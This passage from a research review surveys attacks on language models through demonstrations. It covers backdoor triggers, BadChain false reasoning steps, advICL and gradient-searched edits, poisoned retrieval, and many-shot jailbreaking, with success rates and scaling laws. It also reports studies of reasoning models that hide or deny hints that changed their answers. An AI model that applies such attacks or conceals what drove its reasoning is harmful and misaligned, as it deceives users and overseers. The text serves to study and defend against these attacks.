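GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The difference was largest for the inserted sentence among negative reviews, which succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4 and 22% against GPT-3.5. GPT-4's clean accuracy in that test was 95%, so checking it on ordinary reviews would not have revealed the vulnerability.

The two conspicuous triggers, the token and the sentence, worked better against GPT-4 when half of the 16 demonstrations contained them than when all 16 did, presumably because the reviews without the trigger showed what it changed. Sentence structure and style are harder to pick out, and they worked better as triggers when all 16 demonstrations had them. These differences are uncertain, since several of the rates varied by 20 points or more between runs.

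When every demonstration contained the trigger token, GPT-3.5's clean accuracy fell to 76%, while GPT-4's stayed at 94%. This is surprising, because demonstrations that are all labeled "positive" are consistent with labeling every input positive, and Liu found that small models almost always fail on the missing class when all the labels are the same. The task description in Wang and colleagues' prompts named both labels, which may have helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 used the trigger as an additional feature, whereas the trigger only disrupted GPT-3.5's predictions.

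### Where the trigger goes

A trigger at the beginning of a review tended to work best. When half of the negative reviews contained the trigger, the success rate against GPT-3.5 was 48% with the trigger at the beginning, 41% in the middle and 34% at the end. Against GPT-4 the rates were 85%, 71% and 67%, but the 67% had a standard deviation of 51 points, which means that the attack worked almost every time with some sets of demonstrations and almost never with others. When all 16 demonstrations contained the trigger, its position had little effect on the success rate against GPT-4.

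It is unclear whether triggered examples work better at the start of the list or at the end, next to the question. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both easier to mislead when the triggered examples come last, but their table shows the opposite. The success rate for GPT-3.5 is 62% when the triggered examples come first and 6% when they come last, and for GPT-4 it is 86% and 45%. The contradiction appears in both the paper published at NeurIPS and a later appendix to *DecodingTrust*.

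The text is probably right and the column headings reversed. If the triggered examples come last, the eight labels just before the question are all "positive". That should make the model more inclined to answer "positive" in general, which would raise attack success and lower clean accuracy. GPT-3.5 shows this combination in the column headed "first", where clean accuracy was 78%, against 93% under "last". Kossen and colleagues also found that later examples have more influence. The reversal is an inference from these results, and only repeating the experiment would settle it.

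### Why GPT-4 did worse

Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's vulnerability to its greater ability to follow patterns and instructions. To test the role of instructions, they returned to the two-letter token in mixed reviews, where it had worked poorly, and added a sentence to the task description naming the trigger and the label it should produce. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 11% to 100%, while the model's clean accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose only from 17% to 35%.

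The experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply an arbitrary exception perfectly while doing the ordinary task almost as well as before, and that GPT-3.5 could not. It is weaker evidence about demonstrations than it seems, because the researchers did not test the instruction without the triggered examples, and GPT-4 might have obeyed it just as well without them.

GPT-4 resisted the misleading patterns in HANS better than GPT-3.5 but was more easily misled by triggers. A difference between the tasks could explain both results. In the HANS prompts, every label agreed with the meaning of the text, so a model could label the sentences correctly from their meaning, without the false rule. In the prompts made up of negative reviews, eight of the labels contradicted the text, and only the trigger explained them. A model that is good at finding a rule to fit all the examples will do well on the first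 kind of prompt and pick up the backdoor in the second.

As with reversed labels, the developer sometimes wants the model to follow the examples. A code word might legitimately mark reviews that need different handling. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at learning such a word.

### False steps in worked solutions

Pairing a trigger with a changed answer mostly fails on problems that require several steps of reasoning. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, tested this attack with chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes the working that leads to its answer. When they added a trigger to the question and changed only the final answer, the attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time on any model or task. They argue that a few altered answers are not enough to override a coherent series of steps.

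Their solution was to alter the working as well. An ordinary demonstration consists of a question q, reasoning steps x1 to xM, and an answer a:

[q, x1, x2, …, xM, a]

The altered version adds a trigger t to the question, keeps all the correct steps, inserts one false step x* after them, and ends with the answer that follows from it:

[q + t, x1, x2, …, xM, x*, a*]

The attacker adds a false step to some of the demonstrations and leaves the rest alone. When a later question contains the trigger, the model should solve the problem correctly and then add the false step. In the arithmetic problems, this step multiplied the result by 2.1. In multiple-choice questions it moved the answer to the next letter, and in true-or-false questions it reversed the answer.

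Xiang and colleagues tested four models on six sets of problems, covering arithmetic, common sense and letter manipulation. They tried a pair of symbols and a rare phrase as triggers. The average attack success rates were 97.0% for GPT-4, 87.1% for Google's PaLM 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5 and 76.6% for Meta's Llama 2.

These averages mainly measure whether the model carried out the false step. The researchers also counted how often the final answer was exactly what the attacker wanted, which requires the model to solve the original problem correctly first. With the symbol trigger, GPT-4 scored 97.0% on the first measure and 89.0% on the second on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 82.4% and 47.1% on the harder MATH set. With the phrase trigger, Llama 2 scored 89.1% on the first measure on MATH, but gave the answer the attacker wanted only 6.7% of the time. An attacker who only wants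 wrong answers can therefore use a weaker model, but inflating a figure by a precise amount requires a capable one.

Accuracy on questions without the trigger also fell by varying amounts. GPT-4 scored 90.9% on GSM8K, almost the same as its 91.2% with clean demonstrations. GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH when the demonstrations used the symbol trigger, and Llama 2 fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K when they used the phrase. Drops that large might lead someone to inspect the prompt.

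Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. GPT-4 fits this, with the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and PaLM 2 was slightly more susceptible than GPT-3.5 despite doing much worse on arithmetic. The results with self-consistency, a technique that improves accuracy by generating ten solutions and taking the most common answer, are more persuasive. In 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger, the attack did at least as well with self-consistency as without it. Taking the most common answer removes occasional mistakes but not a false step that appears in most of the solutions.

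The attack has practical limits. The trigger has to appear in the user's question, so Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the prompt, such as a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts messages to a chatbot. Such an attacker could also tell the model to give a wrong answer, but the main advantage of the backdoor is that it stays hidden until the trigger appears. Success can also depend on the trigger's position, which was at the end of the question in the altered demonstrations. When the researchers put it in the middle of the GSM8K test questions, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97% to 6%, although it stayed above 90% on three of the other tasks.

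They also tried shuffling the reasoning steps within each demonstration as a defence. This reduced the attack's success rate on GSM8K to 37.7%, but it also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6% when the demonstrations contained no attack. Shuffling the individual words almost eliminated the attack but lowered that accuracy to 53.5%.

The model writes down the planted step, which helps defenders. A person who read the solution would find an unexplained multiplication by 2.1 at the end. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, it usually described the phrase as calling for a special operation on top of the standard calculation. When the demonstrations had altered answers but no false step, it answered that the phrase seemed to play no significant role.

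### Patterns that the written reasoning omits

Some patterns in demonstrations change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions after arranging the demonstrations so that the correct option was always (A), though nothing in them was false. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that cues of this kind systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and that the written explanations did not mention them. A person checking the reasoning would have seen no sign that the chosen option's position had played a part.

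More recent models also use the position of the correct answers in the demonstrations. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words and marked one of the four options as "correct" at random, so a model with no further information can get only about 25% right. They then put the correct option in the same position in all five demonstrations and in the test question. Every model averaged at least 40% accuracy across the different positions, and some had medians above 95%. The 13 open models had 8 to 32 billion weights and included members of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families.

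The experiment shows that models can detect the pattern and use it. The pattern did not mislead these models, because it pointed to the answer that the researchers scored as correct, and the questions were meaningless, so the models had no better basis for choosing. The models also differed in what they disclosed: GPT-OSS referred openly to the answers in the demonstrations, while Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, median scores fell by between 12.5 and 52 points. Much of the effect therefore depended on having lettered options.

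Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, often fail to disclose that a hint changed their answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it. When further training taught the models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier work in which some reasoning models explicitly denied seeing any hint while using it.

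Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone reading only the answers would miss most of them. The exact rates depend on the method of classification, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Because the hints also included other kinds of cue, such as a user's suggested answer, the results are only indirect evidence about patterns in demonstrations.

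### What an omission proves

Researchers often call a model's reasoning unfaithful when it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such reasoning may only be incomplete, because a model's computation involves many influences at once and a short explanation has to leave some out. In their view, omitting the hint does not prove that the stated reasons had no role.

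A study of three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families placed one of its hints in the demonstrations. It marked the correct option in each of four examples with a black square, then put the same mark next to an option in the test question that the model had not originally chosen. In cases where the model switched to the marked option, its reasoning almost never mentioned the squares.

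They then replaced the written reasoning with three dots to test whether it affected the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the answer changed in as many as 60% of the cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the squares. The reasoning therefore often helped determine the answer, rather than just justifying it afterward, even though it left out the hint.

Their other main test asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* that gave the hinted answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint. For each question they calculated

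faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and averaged the results. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, so the fraction is the probability that none of the *k* chosen responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. The two Llama models stayed below 50%. With the black squares, extra attempts had little effect on any of them.

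Zaman and Srivastava's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of hint that matters most here. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a visual mark, as worth acknowledging. For anyone who relies on written reasoning to detect tampering, it makes little practical difference whether an explanation is unfaithful or incomplete, since either way it fails to reveal the pattern. A more reliable check is to remove the suspected pattern and see whether the answer changes. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) compares each biased question with a version that lacks the cue. Its six biases include misleading squares and demonstrations with consistently wrong answers.

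Models can also mention the relevant evidence in their reasoning and still answer wrongly. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) examines how models read images of repeated elements in which one element differs from the rest. In many cases, models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the difference, began to work out the correct value, and then replaced it with the value that fitted the pattern. Longer reasoning was associated with less bias. The repetition in this study was inside an image rather than in a set of demonstrations.

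## Small edits to examples found by automated search

In the attacks described so far, a person chooses the manipulation, such as a false rule or a trigger word. An attacker can also use a program that tries many small changes to the demonstrations and keeps the ones that push the model towards a wrong answer. The labels stay correct, and the changes may look like typos.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced an attack of this kind called advICL. (They are a different team from the one behind *DecodingTrust*.) Most earlier attacks that edited text changed the question itself. advICL leaves the question and all the labels alone and edits only the inputs of the demonstrations. It looks for edits δ1, …, δN that minimise the probability of the right answer y:

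minimise P(y | x1 + δ1, y1, …, xN + δN, yN, xq)

subject to similarity(xi, xi + δi) ≥ 0.8 for every i

A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program scores how similar the lists are before and after the edit, up to a maximum of 1. Applying the similarity limit to each demonstration separately kept the text more natural than applying a single limit to the whole prompt. On film reviews, human annotators accepted 88% to 90% of the altered prompts as coherent, grammatical and fluent, compared with 65% to 74% under the single limit.

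The program ranks the words in the demonstrations by their effect on the model's answer. Starting with the most influential word, it tries small spelling changes and substitute words, and keeps the change that most reduces the probability of the right answer. It stops when the answer changes or it has tried every word. The attacker needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, but not its weights. They also need to know the question and its right answer, and to run the model many times.

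Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on chatbot conversations. The tasks were sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics (DBpedia), judging film reviews (SST-2), classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), and deciding whether one text entails another (RTE). The results for LLaMA-7B were as follows, where the success rate is the share of previously right answers that became wrong:

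| Task | Accuracy with 8 clean demonstrations | Accuracy with 8 altered demonstrations | Success rate, 1 demonstration | Success rate, 4 | Success rate, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 77.8% | 1.8% | 59.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| SST-2 | 92.2% | 40.2% | 41.9% | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| TREC | 58.4% | 5.4% | 42.0% | 78.4% | 90.8% |
| RTE | 61.8% | 0.0% | 77.6% | 99.7% | 100% |

In one DBpedia prompt, a few misspellings in entries about other subjects changed the model's classification of a footballer from "athlete" (89% probability) to "artist" (48%).

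The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations for every model and task, and Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. However, the attacker could edit every demonstration, and the similarity limit applied to each one separately, so a longer prompt also gave the program more text to change. The experiment doesn't show what happens when unaltered demonstrations are added around a fixed number of altered ones. The 100% success rate on RTE is less impressive because LLaMA-7B got only 61.8% of these two-answer questions right before the attack, so it probably favored many of its right answers only narrowly. SST-2 is a better test, and the attack still cut accuracy on it by more than half.

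### Edits that work on unseen questions

Someone who plants examples in a shared collection usually doesn't know what users will ask. Edits that advICL found for one question often had little effect on others, so Wang and colleagues developed a transferable version. It starts with 15 sample questions that the model answers correctly. The program takes them in random order and runs advICL on each, starting from the current demonstrations. It keeps the new edits only if they lower accuracy on the whole sample, and it goes through the sample three times. Wang and colleagues then tested the result on new questions. These are LLaMA-7B's accuracies with eight demonstrations:

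| Task | Clean demonstrations | Edits made for a single question | Edits made for 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78.6% | 52.7% | 21.7% |
| SST-2 | 93.7% | 71.4% | 55.3% |
| TREC | 59.4% | 54.3% | 29.7% |
| RTE | 63.9% | 65.3% | 57.7% |

Wang and colleagues report these losses as a share of clean accuracy, 72.3% for DBpedia and 41.0% for SST-2. The SST-2 figure understates the damage, because the task has only two labels and the accuracy after the attack, 55.3%, is close to guessing. The attack had little effect on RTE, where it was less effective with eight demonstrations than with one.

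### Attacks that use the model's gradients

*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that requires more access and gives the attacker more control. The attacker is a dishonest model publisher who can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute them too.

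The attack adds a few tokens to the end of each demonstration's input. advICL accepts any wrong answer, whereas this attack aims for one chosen answer, yT, whatever the question. It minimises

loss = −log P(yT | altered prompt)

The program uses gradients to identify tokens that might lower the loss. It then tests a random selection of them on the model, keeps the best, and repeats.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make four models label every film review positive, using SST-2 and a similar dataset, Rotten Tomatoes. With eight altered demonstrations, every model classified at least 99.8% of the positive reviews correctly and at most 0.8% of the negative ones. The attack was less reliable with fewer demonstrations. On SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B still classified 73.4% of negative reviews correctly with two altered demonstrations, but only 8.2% with four.

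An attack modelled on advICL hardly affected the newer models in the same tests. With eight altered demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 85.8% of negative reviews, compared with 81.0% with clean demonstrations. This comparison probably understates what advICL can do, because advICL is designed to cause any error on a known question rather than to force the same answer every time.

The added tokens were also harder to detect automatically than the misspellings. Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. The added tokens raised it only slightly, and the misspellings raised it much more. In Wang and colleagues' own SST-2 tests with eight demonstrations, advICL's edits raised average perplexity from 10.2 to 16.5, even though annotators found most of the text acceptable. The added tokens also kept working when Zhou and colleagues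 attached them to different demonstrations, and tokens found using Rotten Tomatoes worked on SST-2.

The same method can strengthen a jailbreak. When given four demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.5% of the harmful test questions, but adding the tokens found by the search raised this to 62.0%. Zhou and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of those replies may have been useless to an attacker.

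Other researchers have changed how the program distributes its edits or what those edits disrupt. *BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting one limit on the total change to a set of demonstrations and dividing it unevenly among them. The program first uses gradients on sample data to learn how much change to allow at each position. It can then edit demonstrations one at a time as they arrive, without seeing later ones. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2025) describes a search for edits that disturb a model's internal states, and reports that these edits substantially reduced performance in experiments that included GPT-4.

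### Examples retrieved from a collection

Many applications choose demonstrations that resemble the user's question. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes attacks easier. They gave Llama 2 7B eight demonstrations on six classification tasks and compared random selection with three retrieval programs: BM25, which matches words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare meanings. They also tested kNN-ICL, which stores the model's output for each labelled example, finds the examples whose outputs are most similar to the output for the question, and combines their labels with the model's answer.

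The attack figures below show the accuracy lost as a percentage of clean accuracy, averaged over the six tasks. The figures in the column for edited questions are also averaged over three attacks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Edited question | advICL | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 79.9% | 59.0% | 24.1% | 88.8% |
| BM25 | 81.4% | 54.9% | 27.7% | 90.6% |
| SBERT | 83.2% | 54.9% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
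| Instructor | 82.6% | 54.1% | 31.3% | 88.9% |
| kNN-ICL | 80.0% | 56.6% | 77.2% | 65.2% |

Retrieval made the model more accurate and less vulnerable to edited questions, but more vulnerable to edited demonstrations. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies too heavily on examples that closely match the question. On SST-2, however, all three retrieval programs made advICL less successful. kNN-ICL was by far the most vulnerable to advICL, perhaps because small edits change which stored examples count as similar.

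Swapping labels did far more damage than editing text, except with kNN-ICL. An attacker who can change the labels in a collection therefore has little reason to search for subtle edits, unless somebody checks the labels. Filling half the collection with irrelevant text reduced accuracy by only about 5% of its clean value.

advICL was much weaker here than in the original experiments. Its success rate on RTE was 14% with random selection, compared with 100% for LLaMA-7B in 2023, and on TREC it was 19% compared with 91%. Llama 2 may be harder to mislead than its predecessor, but the layout of the prompt could also matter. In the original tests, a different layout for SST-2 raised the success rate against LLaMA-7B from 56% to 87%. Yu and colleagues also found that advICL's edits did not carry over from one model to another, so an attacker may have to run the search on the target model itself.

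Edits can make correct demonstrations harmful even without an automated search. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentiment of film reviews, for instance by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. Replacing all 32 demonstrations with these edited reviews reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 98.2% to 66.0%. Using neutral factual statements in place of the reviews lowered accuracy only mildly, so the larger drop was not simply a failure to identify the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the reversal pattern from the demonstrations and applied it to ordinary reviews.

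The largest models in the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families were almost unaffected, while smaller models in those families still lost some accuracy. The success rates from 2023 may therefore not apply to current large models. However, the researchers did not choose the edits to exploit any particular model's weaknesses, so this result doesn't show that the largest models would resist an automated search.

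### Why one altered example can be enough

A simple mathematical setting shows how a single demonstration can control a model's output. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on linear regression, where each input is a list of numbers and each label is a single number. In each task, a hidden list of weights w determines every label by y = w·x. The model is given M input-label pairs and predicts the label for a new input, xq.

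Their simplest model has one layer and uses linear attention, which leaves out the step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. After training, its prediction is

prediction = (1/M) · (y1x1 + y2x2 + … + yMxM) · W xq

where W is a matrix fixed by training. The model averages the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and takes the product of that average with the transformed query. Adding an amount Δ to one label yj therefore changes the prediction by

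shift = (Δ/M) · (xj · W xq)

Suppose there are ten examples, W is the identity matrix, which leaves the query xq unchanged, and xj · xq = 1. Adding 1 to the label yj then raises the prediction by 0.1, so the attacker has to add 50 to raise it by 5. Larger shifts need proportionally larger changes to the label, which has no upper limit. Anwar and colleagues prove that replacing any one example can produce any prediction, except in cases with zero probability, such as when xj · W xq is zero. If the label isn't zero, the attacker can instead keep it and change the input xj.

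In the experiments, the labels had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a label wrong by 50 would stand out. The linear model is vulnerable because it cannot detect and discard such an outlier. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear regression, has a similar weakness.

The formula also shows why a longer prompt gives only limited protection. With 100 examples instead of ten, the same shift would require changing one label by 500, but an attacker who could alter ten of the 100 labels would again need to change each by only about 50. Anwar and colleagues saw this pattern in larger transformers built like GPT-2, where longer prompts helped if the number of altered examples stayed the same but not if it grew in proportion to the prompt.

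The larger transformers behaved differently in other respects. In an eight-layer model with 40 examples, an attacker could bring the prediction close to the target by changing one input, but generally had to change several labels to do so by editing labels alone. Edits calculated from the formula made the larger models less accurate without steering them to the target. Edits found by search transferred well between small models but poorly between large ones, even when the large models differed only in their random starting weights.

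The results apply less directly to language, because an attacker can replace a sentiment label with another word but can't increase its size. Attacks such as advICL are closer to changing the inputs, and the similarity limit restricts how far each edit can go.

Researchers disagree about whether deeper models are more robust. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that deeper models were more robust and that changing their output took more misleading examples. The examples in that study were all correct, and misled the model by resembling the question while having the opposite answer. Anwar and colleagues instead fitted each attack to its target model. Extra layers may therefore help against misleading examples in general but not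 against a search that targets the model's own weaknesses.

### Training against altered questions

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs, also helped in the regression experiments. Models trained with three altered examples per prompt became much more resistant to attacks that altered seven. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) addresses a different threat, in which the demonstrations are clean and the attacker changes the question. It proves that a model trained against such changes can remain robust on new tasks that it learns from clean demonstrations.

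The proof covers linear transformers and tasks with two classes. Each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, and the two clouds are mirror images centred at μ and −μ. The clouds are the same in every task except for a random rotation, which the model has to infer from the demonstrations. The attacker may move the query by less than the length of μ, since a larger move could erase the difference between the classes. The proof assumes the model has at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the classes differ. That many layers are sufficient but not always necessary. In one of Kumano's experiments, a two-layer model came close to the lowest possible error when r was 10. The training loss must also meet some technical conditions, which the common logistic loss satisfies.

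With T training tasks and N demonstrations per task, the adversarially trained model's error exceeds the lowest possible error under attack by an amount of order

1/√T + 1/N

Both terms shrink to zero as T and N grow. If r is at least 2, ordinary training leaves a fixed gap that no amount of data can close. The reason lies in how the best classifier weights each direction. In the simplest case, where the directions vary independently, the weight is

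μi / (λi + τ)

where μi is half the distance between the class centres in direction i, λi is the variance in that direction, and τ is zero when there is no attack and rises with the attacker's strength. Without an attack, a direction with very low variance can get a large weight even if the classes barely differ there. An attacker can exploit this with a small move in that direction. Adversarial training in effect adds τ, which reduces the weight.

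Kumano also proves that this robustness can lower accuracy on unaltered questions and that it requires more demonstrations. Ordinary prediction can come within a given margin of the best possible error with just one demonstration, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Six-layer transformers with standard attention showed a similar trade-off on images. On pairs of classes from the Caltech-256 collection, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 78.0% to 74.6%.

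The proof assumes clean demonstrations, so it gives no guarantee against advICL or the other attacks that edit demonstrations. Kumano also notes that the method's practical value at the scale of modern foundation models is still unknown.

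## Hundreds of examples of harmful answers: many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can jailbreak a model by demonstration without an automated search. The attacker writes ordinary examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests and puts the real request after them. If the model still refuses, the attacker can add more examples, and their number greatly affects whether the attack succeeds.

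### A few demonstrations of compliance

Wei, Wang and colleagues named the short version the In-Context Attack. They chose 20 requests at random from AdvBench and obtained harmful answers to them by running an automated jailbreak on Vicuna-7B. They then placed up to 20 of these request-answer pairs in front of each new request. To check whether the attack had worked, they searched the response for standard refusal phrases and asked a judge model, and a person settled any disagreement. The last column of the table uses harmful requests from HarmBench, and the others use requests from AdvBench. A dash means the researchers did not run the test, mostly because the prompt would not fit.

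| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% | 65% |

The In-Context Attack's success rate against GPT-4 on AdvBench rose from 1% with five demonstrations to 79% with fifteen, so a safety test that stopped at five would have missed the problem. HarmBench is a harder test for the attack because the demonstrations came from AdvBench. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4 on HarmBench, well above the 43% that HarmBench lists for the best of three competing attacks, even though the In-Context Attack sends only one prompt per request.

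Wei and colleagues also worked out how many demonstrations should be enough. They started from the mixture described earlier, in which λ is the weight on the harmful distribution. A harmful answer in the prompt is more probable under the harmful distribution, so it counts as evidence for that distribution and shifts weight towards it. Suppose that each demonstration's answer has a log-probability at least Δ higher under the harmful distribution than under the safe one. Then it is enough to have

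k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

demonstrations to bring the expected harmfulness of the response, on a scale from 0 to 1, within ε of what the harmful distribution alone would produce. With Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 9.9, so ten demonstrations are enough. If safety training made λ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only seven more.

This result depends on every demonstration supplying at least Δ of new evidence, however many came before it. Experiments with longer prompts suggest that later demonstrations add less.

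### Scaling up to hundreds

In 2023 the longest prompts that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that uses these longer prompts. They generated questions and harmful answers with a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They then shuffled hundreds of these question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and the target model, added the real request at the end, and sent everything as a single prompt. The standard version of the attack requires a programming interface that accepts invented assistant messages, which the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites did not accept.

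Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, then a leading model from Anthropic, in three settings. In the first, the attacker made malicious requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation. The second was a personality test of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and the attacker wanted the model to give the malevolent answers. In the third, the attacker wanted the model to respond to harmless questions by insulting the user.

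The attack did not work on Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations, but it worked consistently with 256, the largest number mentioned in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a plain-language summary of the research. Even with many demonstrations, the attack sometimes failed. For example, a prompt with 205 demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. The success rate on malicious requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, while in the other two settings Claude 2.0 adopted the bad behaviour almost completely. The researchers counted successes with a classifier that detects refusals, so these rates measure how often the model complied, not how useful its answers would have been to a criminal.

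Anil and colleagues used the personality test to compare five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five adopt the malevolent answers. Claiming to lack empathy does not itself hurt anyone, so this is weaker evidence of danger than the results for malicious requests, but it does show that the vulnerability was not specific to one company's safety training.

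A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using HarmBench. Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher success rate than the other methods in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Measuring answers that are still unlikely

When harmful answers are rare, an attack's measured success rate may not reveal a large increase in their probability. Suppose that extra demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A researcher who sampled a hundred responses before and after would probably see no harmful ones in either sample and conclude that the demonstrations had no effect.

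Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They took a request q* with a prepared harmful answer a*, placed n demonstrations in front of it, and calculated how probable the model considered that answer:

NLL = average of −log P(a* | q1, a1, …, qn, an, q*)

The average covers many requests and many sets of demonstrations. A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. In the example above, the NLL would fall from 13.8 to 9.2, so the change would be obvious long before a sample contained a harmful response.

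For a one-word answer, the NLL converts directly into a probability. An NLL of 0.69 corresponds to 50%, and 0.05 to 95%. For a longer answer, it gives only the probability of that exact wording. In one experiment, the NLL of the prepared insults was mostly between about 120 and 140. The model was therefore extremely unlikely to produce any of them word for word, but it could insult the user in countless other ways. For long answers, the change in NLL as the prompt grows is more useful than the value itself.

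### The power law

In all three settings, the NLL followed the same kind of curve:

NLL = C · n^(−a) + K

- **n** is the number of demonstrations.
- **C** sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the NLL with a single demonstration, so a model that strongly resists the behaviour at first has a high C.
- **a** is the exponent, which determines how quickly the NLL falls as the attacker adds demonstrations. If a were zero, more demonstrations would make no difference.
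- **K** is the value that the NLL approaches as n becomes very large. Long answers would normally have a K above zero, because examples cannot tell the model exactly which words to use.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − a · log n

which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line has a height of log C at n = 1 and slopes downwards at a rate of a. Anil and colleagues describe the height as a measure of how likely the attack is to succeed with no demonstrations. Strictly, the formula does not apply at n = 0, so it is a measure of how the model behaves near the start.

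The same formula shows how many demonstrations an attacker needs. Suppose the attack succeeds once the NLL falls to some threshold T. With K = 0, this happens when

n = (C / T)^(1/a)

If the developer doubles C and leaves a unchanged, the required number of demonstrations becomes (2C / T)^(1/a), which is 2^(1/a) times as large. If a is 0.25, a value chosen for illustration, the factor is 2^4 = 16, so an attack that used to need 128 demonstrations would now need 2,048. If a is 0.5, the factor is only 4.

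Doubling C therefore hinders attacks that use short prompts, but a long enough prompt can overcome it. Lowering a would be more valuable because each added demonstration would then have less effect. In these experiments, ordinary safety training mainly raised C and did not reduce a.

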